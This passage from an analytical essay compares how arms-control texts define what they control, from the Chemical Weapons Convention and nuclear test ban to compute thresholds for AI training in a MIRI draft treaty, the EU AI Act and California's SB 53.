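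A year later the Conference extended the rule to Schedule 1 chemicals with the OPCW's *Understanding Relating to the Concept of “Captive Use”* (2005). The scientific advisers said they knew of no current manufacturing process that passed through a Schedule 1 chemical, although the chemical literature describes such routes. The members decided to act before a case arose. They also recognized that if a valuable medicine one day required a Schedule 1 intermediate, the limit of 10 kilograms a year might prevent anyone from making enough of the medicine. They therefore instructed the OPCW's Executive Council to act promptly on any request to change the limit for such a chemical.

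The question of captive use of Schedule 1 chemicals went unanswered for 13 years after the negotiators passed a document on it to the OPCW's founders in 1992. The eventual decision was easier to adopt than the one on aerosols, probably because it changed only what companies report and didn't require any government to give up a weapon or a police tactic.

### Biological processes

The definition of production also leaves some doubt about chemicals made by living cells. Yeast turns sugar into alcohol through chemical reactions, so "formation through chemical reaction" seems to include fermentation. Other parts of Article II support this reading, since they cover toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production" and precursors used to produce a toxic chemical "by whatever method". Schedule 1 also includes ricin, a poison that comes from castor beans.

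The doubt arises mainly over unlisted organic chemicals, because the reporting rules for them refer to chemicals "produced by synthesis". Some governments take synthesis to mean conventional chemistry in a reactor. If it also includes biological processes, a distillery that makes 500 tonnes of alcohol a year would be a declarable chemical plant, as would many other sites that nobody regards as dangerous. But if it doesn't, a company could make a worrying chemical in engineered microbes and report nothing, while a competitor making the same chemical by conventional chemistry would have to declare it.

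The OPCW's scientific advisers have favoured covering any process designed to form a chemical, since they see no scientific basis for treating chemical and biological production differently. They are right about the science, but the member states also have to consider the number of inspections, and have not settled the point with a decision like those on captive use. The uncertainty affects only reporting, because growing a toxin as a weapon violates the general ban however "synthesis" is defined.

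### Mixtures and low concentrations

Company B's ink also raises the question of whether mixtures count, because its thiodiglycol is now one ingredient among several. Governments would have to track paints, cleaning fluids and cosmetics if every product with a trace of a scheduled chemical counted, but exempting all mixtures would let a company avoid reporting by adding water.

The Convention left low-concentration limits to the Conference, which dealt with the easier lists first. In 2000 it adopted guidelines for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3, under which a mixture needs no declaration if it contains 30 per cent or less of the chemical. It did not set limits for the more toxic chemicals in Schedule 2A until 2009. A mixture with 1 per cent or less of these is exempt, as is one with up to 10 per cent if the yearly amount stays below the level at which inspections begin. The OPCW's *Declarations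 Handbook* (2013), a guide for the national officials who prepare declarations, incorporated the 2009 decision. The OPCW had revised the guide three times by the 2022 edition, *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022).

Suppose company B's ink is 25 per cent thiodiglycol and a customer blends 20 tonnes of it with other inks. The customer has processed five tonnes of thiodiglycol, five times the normal threshold, but does not have to report it because the ink is less than 30 per cent thiodiglycol. Company B still has to report, because it started with the pure chemical.

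The limits greatly reduce paperwork but leave a small risk. Somebody could buy the ink and extract the thiodiglycol, but this takes equipment and effort, and pure thiodiglycol would be a more attractive target. The stricter limits for Schedule 2A make sense because a small amount of a very toxic chemical can pose a risk even when diluted.

### Adding the Novichok agents

The schedules went unchanged for more than two decades. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Novichoks were not on any of the schedules. The Novichok used in the attack was still a chemical weapon, because the Convention covers any toxic chemical used to poison people, but laboratories did not have to report making Novichoks, and the Schedule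 1 limits did not apply to these agents.

On 27 November 2019 the Conference added Novichoks to Schedule 1. The text appears in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) under the heading "Technical change". Under the Convention, technical changes to the annexes follow a simpler procedure in which they do not need ratification and one opposing vote does not block them. Even so, the members took nearly 21 months after the attack to make the change, while Russia denied any part in it. They adopted both a proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and a separate one from Russia.

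Some of the new entries, like the older entry for sarin, cover a family of molecules instead of a single substance. The molecules share a core, but the groups attached to it can vary within limits. Family entries make it harder to avoid the list by altering one part of a molecule, though a chemist can still move outside the family.

Listing also has a drawback. An entry has to describe the chemical precisely enough for companies and customs officers to recognise it, so anyone who reads it can learn which molecules governments consider dangerous. Before Salisbury, this was one reason for keeping Novichoks out of public documents.

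### New chemicals designed with AI

The OPCW's members have begun to ask whether AI will strain these definitions. At their November 2025 meeting, thirteen countries and the European Union spoke on the agenda item "Emerging technologies", for which the staff had circulated two papers on AI. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records no decision under that item.

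A group of 15 advisers, including members of the Scientific Advisory Board, spent 2025 studying AI and published the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026. They found that AI tools can propose new molecules with chosen properties and plan ways to make them, which reduces the expertise and time a weapons programme needs. Future threats may therefore fall outside the existing schedules. The advisers want the OPCW to use similar tools to look for dangerous molecules related to known agents and for synthesis routes that start from unlisted chemicals.

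None of the 16 recommendations would change a definition. The ban has little need for a new one, because it already covers any molecule made to poison people, including one that software designed last week. The schedules are more likely to fall behind, because the treaty's members needed almost 21 months to list agents that specialists had known about for decades, and software can generate variants far faster.

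The advisers also propose a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as a customer acquiring a toxic chemical or a new variant of one "without legitimate context". This applies the purpose test to individual customers, and the authorities would face the same difficulty of judging a customer's intent from their purchases.

Remote laboratories separate the person who decides a chemical's purpose from the place where it forms. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots run the experiment at the provider's site, perhaps in another country. The OPCW's advisers cite a count of 15 organisations offering this service. Under Article II, production takes place where the chemical forms, so the host country has to declare any scheduled chemical above the threshold. But the provider may not know the purpose of the reactions it runs, and the customer,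 who does, has no plant to declare.

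## The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty: leaving the key term undefined

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines "production", but its members still spent years settling what the word covered. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, who began work in the same Geneva conference in January 1994, left their central term, "nuclear explosion", undefined. Article I, as given in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), obliges each party "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty does not specify whether an explosion can be too small to count.

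The wording comes from a 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Its negotiators added "any other nuclear explosion" because weapon designers can learn as much from a blast that digs a canal as from a declared test. The ban therefore applies regardless of purpose, unlike the rule for toxic chemicals. China pressed for an exception for peaceful explosions until June 1996, then withdrew the proposal.

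### The yields that the nuclear powers wanted to keep

Scientists express the energy of a nuclear explosion, its yield, as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tonnes, or 15 kilotons. In a hydronuclear experiment, scientists fire a weapon's chemical explosive around a reduced amount of plutonium or uranium, so that a chain reaction starts but dies out after releasing very little energy. The results help them check a weapon's safety and their computer models.

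All five recognised nuclear powers said they wanted a comprehensive ban, but they met privately to discuss "activities not prohibited". Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations by a researcher who followed them from Geneva, reports the yields that each wanted to permit in 1994:

| Country | Yield it wanted to permit |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| Britain | About 45 kilograms |
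| Russia | Up to 10 tonnes |
| France | 100 to 300 tonnes |
| China | No figure offered, but perhaps 500 tonnes if the others insisted on a threshold |

The American figure came from a safety standard, which considered a warhead safe if a hard knock, such as a bullet strike, had less than one chance in a million of producing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms. American officials called this level "zero" and described it as a margin for error, not a threshold. The highest French figure was more than 160,000 times larger.

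The treaty leaves its key term undefined partly because, according to Johnson, every nuclear power except China at first wanted ambiguity that would let it continue low-yield tests. China asked for "strict, precise and clear-cut texts" because it feared that its more advanced rivals would gain most from loopholes.

### How "zero yield" became the shared reading

In March 1995 Australia proposed the wording now in the treaty. That June the Pentagon was arguing that the treaty should allow explosions of up to 500 tonnes, and France announced that it would resume testing in the Pacific. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at an American environmental group, had shown that explosions of 100 to 200 tonnes would let designers study fusion and partly check new weapons. In August JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, reported that explosions below a kiloton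 would add little to the safety of existing weapons.

On 10 August, France accepted a ban with no permitted yield, and the next day Bill Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". Britain followed in September. By the end of March 1996, China had agreed to drop its own phrase, "release of nuclear energy", because the others now shared its reading. In May, Russia formally accepted that the ban would apply "without any 'thresholds'".

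Accounts differ on what persuaded Clinton. In *Basic Obligations of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kurosawa (1998) thinks the JASON report was probably decisive. Johnson gives most of the credit to public protest and says officials used the technical arguments mainly to justify their choice. Johnson had campaigned for a test ban, which may have influenced this judgement. The two explanations are nevertheless compatible.

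Australia's wording on explosions stayed the same throughout. Before August 1995, the American government backed it while planning to allow itself yields of up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent. Afterwards, the government read the same wording as a ban on any yield. The Arms Control Association therefore bases the zero-yield reading on the negotiating record and Clinton's proposal.

All five nuclear powers put the zero-yield understanding on record, most of them in formal statements to the conference. This gives it a firmer basis than the spoken assurance that American negotiators accepted in the ABM talks.

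### The case for leaving the term undefined

The official American analysis, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, calls a technical definition unnecessary and probably "problematic". India's attempt at a definition shows some of the difficulty. In June 1995 it proposed banning any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material "by chemical explosive or other means". This would have prohibited laser fusion experiments, which compress tiny fuel pellets, although India itself wanted to do such research.

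Diplomats now usually explain the ban in terms of chain reactions. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the parties understand the ban to cover explosions that produce a "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction". In a supercritical reaction, each atom that splits causes more than one other to split, on average. If 100 atoms split and each causes an average of 1.1 more to split, about 1.4 million split in the hundredth generation. If the average is 0.9, the reaction is subcritical and stops after about 1,000 atoms have split in total.

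Even this would be an awkward definition by itself. Some research reactors briefly become supercritical to produce a short pulse, and the American analysis lists them among permitted activities. The drafters would have needed exceptions for reactors and laser fusion, and more as physicists devised new experiments. In ordinary speech, the word "explosion" already excludes a working reactor.

A numerical limit would have avoided some of these problems but made a class of nuclear tests lawful. If the treaty had allowed yields of up to 45 kilograms, a government could have openly dug a tunnel and installed a device for an experiment with a planned yield of 40 kilograms. Preparations for a much larger test can look the same from outside. The government would also have had a strong incentive to get as much as possible out of the permitted yield. Under a zero limit, evidence that proves a nuclear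 explosion took place also proves a violation.

However, a zero limit is no easier to check at very low yields. The treaty's worldwide monitoring network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and smaller ones near some old test sites. A secret 40-kilogram experiment would probably go undetected under either rule.

The negotiators also left out activities short of an explosion. Sweden and Germany wanted to ban preparations for a test, but opponents objected that these were hard to define and costly to verify. Indonesia wanted to ban all weapons testing, including computer simulation. Russia replied that nobody could verify whether a simulation was taking place.

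Subcritical experiments therefore remain lawful. In the first American experiment after the treaty, in July 1997, scientists used about 75 kilograms of explosive to shock pieces of plutonium in a tunnel in Nevada. The pieces weighed less than 1.5 kilograms in total, and the largest weighed 70 grams, so no self-sustaining reaction could begin. Kurosawa considers allowing such experiments a shortcoming of the treaty because they help nuclear powers keep their weapons effective.

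### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union had already tried a numerical limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which banned underground weapons tests with yields above 150 kilotons. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for peaceful explosions, so neither side could evade the first treaty by calling a weapons test peaceful. Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

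The limit was precise, but each side had to estimate the other's yields from distant earthquake sensors. Seismologists use a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The value of a depends on the rock. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the shock than the colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a bomb of the same yield produced a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. If b is 0.75 and the Soviet site adds 0.3 to the magnitude, an analyst who used the Nevada formula would overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5. A lawful 150-kiloton test would look like an unlawful one of about 380 kilotons.

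American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the officials had not corrected enough for the rock. Michael Krepon describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years amid "arguments over Soviet cheating", in a 2011 article that appears in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its explosions at close range. Technicians buried a cable near the bomb and estimated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Nuclear Museum, 16 years after they signed it.

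The dispute was long, but better measurements could settle it because both sides accepted the numerical limit. The limit did much less to slow weapons development. Kurosawa notes that many underground tests took place in the 1970s and 1980s and that nuclear weapons continued to grow more sophisticated.

### Allegations about Russia and China

In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not observing the zero-yield standard. That August the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, but it did not conclude that China had broken its commitments. The phrase "tests or experiments" left open whether China had done anything prohibited, because subcritical experiments are lawful.

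On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had been preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also repeated an earlier American assessment that Russia had conducted "supercritical nuclear weapons tests", as KRDO reported.

DiNanno said China had hidden its test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that decoupling in rock like that at China's test site could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes.

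The monitoring network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said they were far too small for the network to determine their cause from these data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

China called the accusation groundless. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, pointed out that the network had not detected an event with the characteristics of a nuclear test (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The lack of a detection does not establish that no test took place. Russia's ambassador in Geneva warned that renewed American testing would cause a "domino effect" (AFP, *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'*, 2026).

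A definition would have done little to resolve the Chinese case, because both governments would call a 300-tonne blast a nuclear explosion. They disagree about whether one happened. The allegation about Russia is closer to the boundary of what the treaty bans, since a supercritical experiment with a tiny yield would take place at the same sites as lawful subcritical ones. But Russia accepted in 1996 that the ban has no yield threshold, so that dispute is also mainly about evidence.

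The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, which requires 44 named states to ratify it. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, count nine whose ratification is missing, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) that 179 countries had ratified the treaty by September 2026.

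In October 2025, Donald Trump added to the confusion by ordering the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. "Testing" is a much vaguer word than "explosion", and Lewis and Stein (2025) observe in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that some people took the order to mean explosions while others thought it referred to missiles. The Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests the weapons themselves, and it does so constantly without nuclear explosions.

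Some recent efforts have focused on evidence. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). In October the Trump administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, as Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. In November about 250 experts practised an on-site inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

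### "Manufacture" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids countries without nuclear weapons to "manufacture" them, but it doesn't specify when manufacture begins. A weapons programme may start with calculations, move on to experiments and making parts, and assemble a bomb years later.

William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, discussed the meaning of "manufacture" before the Senate in July 1968. He thought no general definition could satisfactorily cover every situation, so he gave examples instead. Evidence that an activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive would suggest a violation. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would making components with no other use. Enriching uranium or stockpiling nuclear material for a peaceful programme would not violate the ban if done under international safeguards.

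Foster's examples combine a purpose test with cases that count as manufacture and cases that do not. Under them, a finished bomb casing clearly counts and an inspected fuel plant clearly does not, but research with both civil and military uses is harder to classify. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive, but that these activities had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this was manufacture.

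The IAEA has acted against Iran without settling that argument. In 2005 and again in June 2025, its board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, which requires the country to declare its nuclear material. Inspectors can compare a declaration with what they find without deciding whether a government has started to make a bomb.

### When an undefined term works

The term "nuclear explosion" has worked well for the cases that matter most. The monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests, and nobody needed a definition to recognise them as nuclear explosions. The term's meaning is unclear only at very small yields, where the military benefit is also limited. According to the National Academies study, an experiment just above the point of criticality would help mainly with safety, computer models and some simple weapon designs. A government seeking improved designs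 would gain more from tests of 100 tonnes to a kiloton, which anyone would call nuclear explosions.

"Manufacture" is vaguer, and the uncertain cases are more dangerous, because a country could complete much of the work on a bomb before everyone agreed it had begun manufacturing one. This vagueness has been manageable largely because safeguards set precise rules for how countries handle the material every bomb needs. Without those rules, other governments would have had to infer Iran's purpose from scattered research.

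Leaving a term undefined does not remove a disagreement about what it should cover. In early 1995 the nuclear powers could have signed Australia's text while interpreting it to allow explosive yields ranging from 1.8 kilograms to several hundred tonnes, and each could later have accused the others of cheating. The text became workable once they had agreed that the limit was zero. SALT II's negotiators also left a heavy bomber's "mission" undefined, but they had not agreed on whether the Backfire counted as a heavy bomber and had to deal with it outside the treaty.

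## Definitions of AI training in draft treaties and current law

The test ban leaves "nuclear explosion" undefined, and the main AI laws similarly leave "training" undefined, even though the European Union and California both impose duties based on how much computation a developer uses for it. The most detailed definition is in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, which no government has adopted.

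### What counts as a training run

Article II of the draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether it uses gradients or another search or learning method. It gives examples, including pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts). The examples do not limit the definition, so a new way of adjusting parameters would count as soon as it was used. The definition has no minimum size, so fine-tuning a small model on a laptop is a training run. Nobody has to report a run that small because it is far below the draft's thresholds.

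The definition leaves out anything that improves a model's performance without changing its weights. A separate definition, of "methods used to create frontier models", explicitly excludes techniques "such as prompting". Under the draft, a company would not be training a finished model by giving it better instructions, a searchable archive and ten times as long to work on each problem, even though these changes may let it solve problems it could not solve before.

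Scher and colleagues mention OpenAI's o-series, models that do better with more computation per answer, as an early sign that large training runs may become less important. They still put no limit on inference, because checking whether somebody is creating a new model is much easier than checking what an existing one is doing. They also thought it was not obvious that running the models of August 2025 could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They write that if a model could automate much of AI development, an agreement would have to control inference as well. Amodei's proposed waiting period, which restricts how developers may use a new model, deals with that situation.

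The definition is less clear about computation that contributes to a training run without changing any weights. A developer might spend 10²⁵ operations having an old model write worked solutions to problems, then spend 9 × 10²³ training a new model on the best of them. The training run is just below the threshold for the draft's ban. Writing the solutions is inference, and the text does not specify whether it counts toward the threshold. If it doesn't, the threshold applies to less than a tenth of the computation that went into the new model.

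### Where pre-training ends

The draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training, which it defines to include any training of a model that existed before the agreement, whatever stage that model had reached. Scher and colleagues explain that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using these models, but they could stop large modifications.

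The commentary describes the lower limit as meant for these older models, but the text applies it to new ones too. For example, a company might train a new model on text with 10²³ operations, then use 2 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning on programming problems. The total is less than a third of the main limit of 10²⁴, but the reinforcement learning exceeds the post-training limit of 10²³.

The company could try to avoid this by classifying the reinforcement learning as pre-training. The draft allows pre-training to include reinforcement learning if it comes before any adaptation to a particular task or domain. The run's legality would then depend on whether programming is a "domain" or a general skill. Inspectors could not settle that question even with access to the code and data.

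Article II also does not specify whether to add up successive runs on the same model. Nine post-training runs of 9 × 10²² operations each would total about 8 × 10²³, eight times the post-training limit, although no single run would exceed it. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, so the protection would depend on their judgement rather than on the numerical limit.

### The thresholds and the 16-chip limit

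| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports it in advance, with all code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve it in writing at the site |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Runs that need approval may use only techniques on a list that the agreement's technical body maintains. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. They set the threshold for a ban slightly below that level to leave a margin for better algorithms.

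A developer can't get under a threshold by using less precise arithmetic. Chips work faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, the draft's standard. But the draft counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents on undeclared clusters is meant to stop people from training large models out of sight. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would take around a week to reach 10²² operations. At the chips' full 16-bit speed, the calculation is:

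16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

No real training run keeps its chips fully busy. The commentary gets the same 7.3 days by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, at 50 per cent utilisation, and calls these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Other assumptions give different times:

| Arithmetic and utilisation | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁴ |
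|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 100% | 3.7 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 8-bit, 50%, or 16-bit, 100% | 7.3 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 16-bit, 50% | 15 days | 21 weeks | 4 years |
| 16-bit, 40% | 18 days | 26 weeks | 5 years |

The claim of a week is therefore right for an efficient operator, but an ordinary one would more likely need two to three weeks. Scher and colleagues conclude that reaching the prohibited level of 10²⁴ on undeclared chips would be somewhat impractical. But the prohibited level for post-training is only 10²³. Under their assumptions, somebody with 16 undeclared H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could pass it in ten weeks. The chip limit makes the main threshold much harder to breach secretly than the post-training one.

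The draft defines a cluster by what it could do, regardless of how its owner uses it. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over any network. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify as a cluster. Scher and colleagues considered defining "AI chips" precisely but found no clear boundary between them and other advanced chips, so they rely on total capacity.

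They also cap a cluster's memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a large run across many small sites. NVIDIA's H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s would exceed the cap even though they are only ten H100-equivalents. A version of the draft on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It limits computing speed but not memory.

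### Exceptions and changes

The technical body may authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A training run covered by an exception may exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision, and smaller runs may receive a presumption of approval. The exceptions depend on the purpose of the training, but inspectors apply this test before training starts and can examine the code and data. If a model trained on medical literature turned out to be good at other things, they would find it harder to control how its owner used it after training.

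The two versions of the draft differ on who gives approval. In the web version from If Anyone Builds It, an exception needs a two-thirds vote of the executive council, and a developer may start a training run if the supervising agency has not replied within 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time. In the later paper, American and Chinese inspectors must both sign, so the lack of a reply never counts as approval. The paper's rule is safer but lets each government delay the other's research indefinitely.

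The director-general's 30-day emergency power covers the training thresholds, the size of undeclared clusters and the boundaries of banned research. An emergency change can stay in force longer only if the executive council agrees by consensus. If better algorithms made a training run of 10²⁴ operations dangerous, either the United States or China could therefore stop a lower threshold from becoming permanent.

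### Precedents that the draft cites

Scher and colleagues attach notes on precedent to most of the draft's articles, but caution that a precedent shows only that a measure is politically and practically feasible.

| Article | Subject | Precedents cited |
|---|---|---|
| I | General commitment | Non-Proliferation Treaty; protocol on blinding laser weapons |
| II | Definitions | None |
| III | Institutions | INF Treaty; START I, START II and New START; Non-Proliferation Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention |
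| IV | Limits on training | Threshold Test Ban Treaty; Washington Naval Treaty of 1922; START |
| V | Moving chips to declared sites | Washington Naval Treaty; START; Chemical Weapons Convention; Non-Proliferation Treaty; SALT I, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty on leaving satellites alone |
| VI | Chip production | INF Treaty; Non-Proliferation Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention; international export-control groups |
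| VII | Checking how owners use chips | INF Treaty; START's exchange of missile-test data; IAEA cameras and seals |
| VIII | Restricted research | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, among others |

The article on definitions is the only one of the eight articles without a note on precedent. Its definition of AI comes from a US Senate bill to protect whistleblowers, and Scher and colleagues think it may be too broad because it might cover a spellchecker. They took the term "national technical means" from past treaties, but none of the methods those treaties used to define what they limited.

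The notes on the first seven articles do not mention SALT II's observable differences or START's type rule and presumption about large bombers. They cite the ABM Treaty only for its rule on satellites, not for defining interceptors by how they had been tested. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention for its inspections and export rules, but not for its purpose test or its definition of production.

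Even so, the draft contains some similar rules. It counts a broken chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, much as START counted an empty silo as holding a missile. Anyone who trains a model in violation of the limits "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. This removes the need to prove intent, but the definition gives the accused government no way to rebut the assumption. The technical body may also limit the bandwidth between chips to rule out large-scale training.

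The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a mixed precedent for Article IV. Scher and colleagues are right that numerical caps prevent disputes over what words mean, but the United States and the Soviet Union still spent years arguing over whether particular explosions had exceeded the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would need an agreed way of measuring operations on another party's chips.

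### The EU and California

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to defining training in its definition of training data, which is data used to train a system by "fitting its learnable parameters". This is close to the MIRI definition. However, the Act's threshold counts more computation than the fitting. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, includes computation for all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The developer in the earlier example would therefore have to count the 10²⁵ operations its old model used to write solutions.

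The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. As with large bombers under START, the developer may argue that its model is an exception but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

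The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video from instructions. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model.

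Like START's margins for deciding when a longer missile was a new type, the European one-third rule measures a change against the original item. The MIRI draft uses a fixed number. OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Under the European rule, another company could use nearly 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations to modify it before the duties passed to that company. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to stop at 10²³, about a seventeenth as many. The European rule determines who is responsible for a model, while the MIRI rule determines whether the work may happen at all.

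California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Counting these together closes the gap that the MIRI draft leaves for successive runs. A developer that has trained such a model, or started to, must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model. Heavier duties apply if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The revenue test doesn't measure what a model can do, but it is easy to check and spares smaller firms these duties.

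| Text | Threshold | What counts towards it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ | Each training run | Approval or prohibition |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | All computation meant to improve the model before deployment | Presumption of systemic risk |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The original run and the developer's later modifications | Publication and reporting |

The lowest prohibited level in the MIRI draft is a thousandth of California's reporting threshold. Governments can tolerate a high threshold for reporting because missing a few models does limited damage. A ban meant to prevent superintelligence needs a lower threshold, so it affects far more developers who are not trying to build superintelligence.

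### A bill that defines the result

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would define what it prohibits by capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, before releasing the full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and direct the US government to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

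*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or "can easily be modified" to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

Neither definition depends on how developers built the system, so a company could not escape the ban by using a more efficient algorithm. But the first does not specify which humans to compare the system with, or in how many domains. Some chatbots on sale in 2026 might qualify if the standard is an average adult, but perhaps nothing does yet if it is the best specialist in every field. "Easily" raises the same difficulty as the converted B-52s, because the summary sets no limit on how much money or time an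 easy modification can take.

The second definition resembles one in the MIRI draft, which describes superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for this. Scher and colleagues use this definition to state the treaty's aim, and set the enforceable limits in numbers of operations. They write that they would prefer to limit training by the resulting model's capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict these before training it. Under a ban defined by capability, a company might not learn that its model was illegal until after training it.

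### How compute thresholds age

A threshold in operations is a proxy for capability, but the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate a factor of about six. The earlier estimate was based on how well models predict text, while the later one was based on scores on a range of tests and so may include improvements from post-training that the earlier one missed.

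The difference matters because the gains compound. If the MIRI ban began today at 10²⁴ operations, a developer could later reach the same capability with much less:

| Years later | Operations needed, with threefold annual gains | Operations needed, with sixfold annual gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

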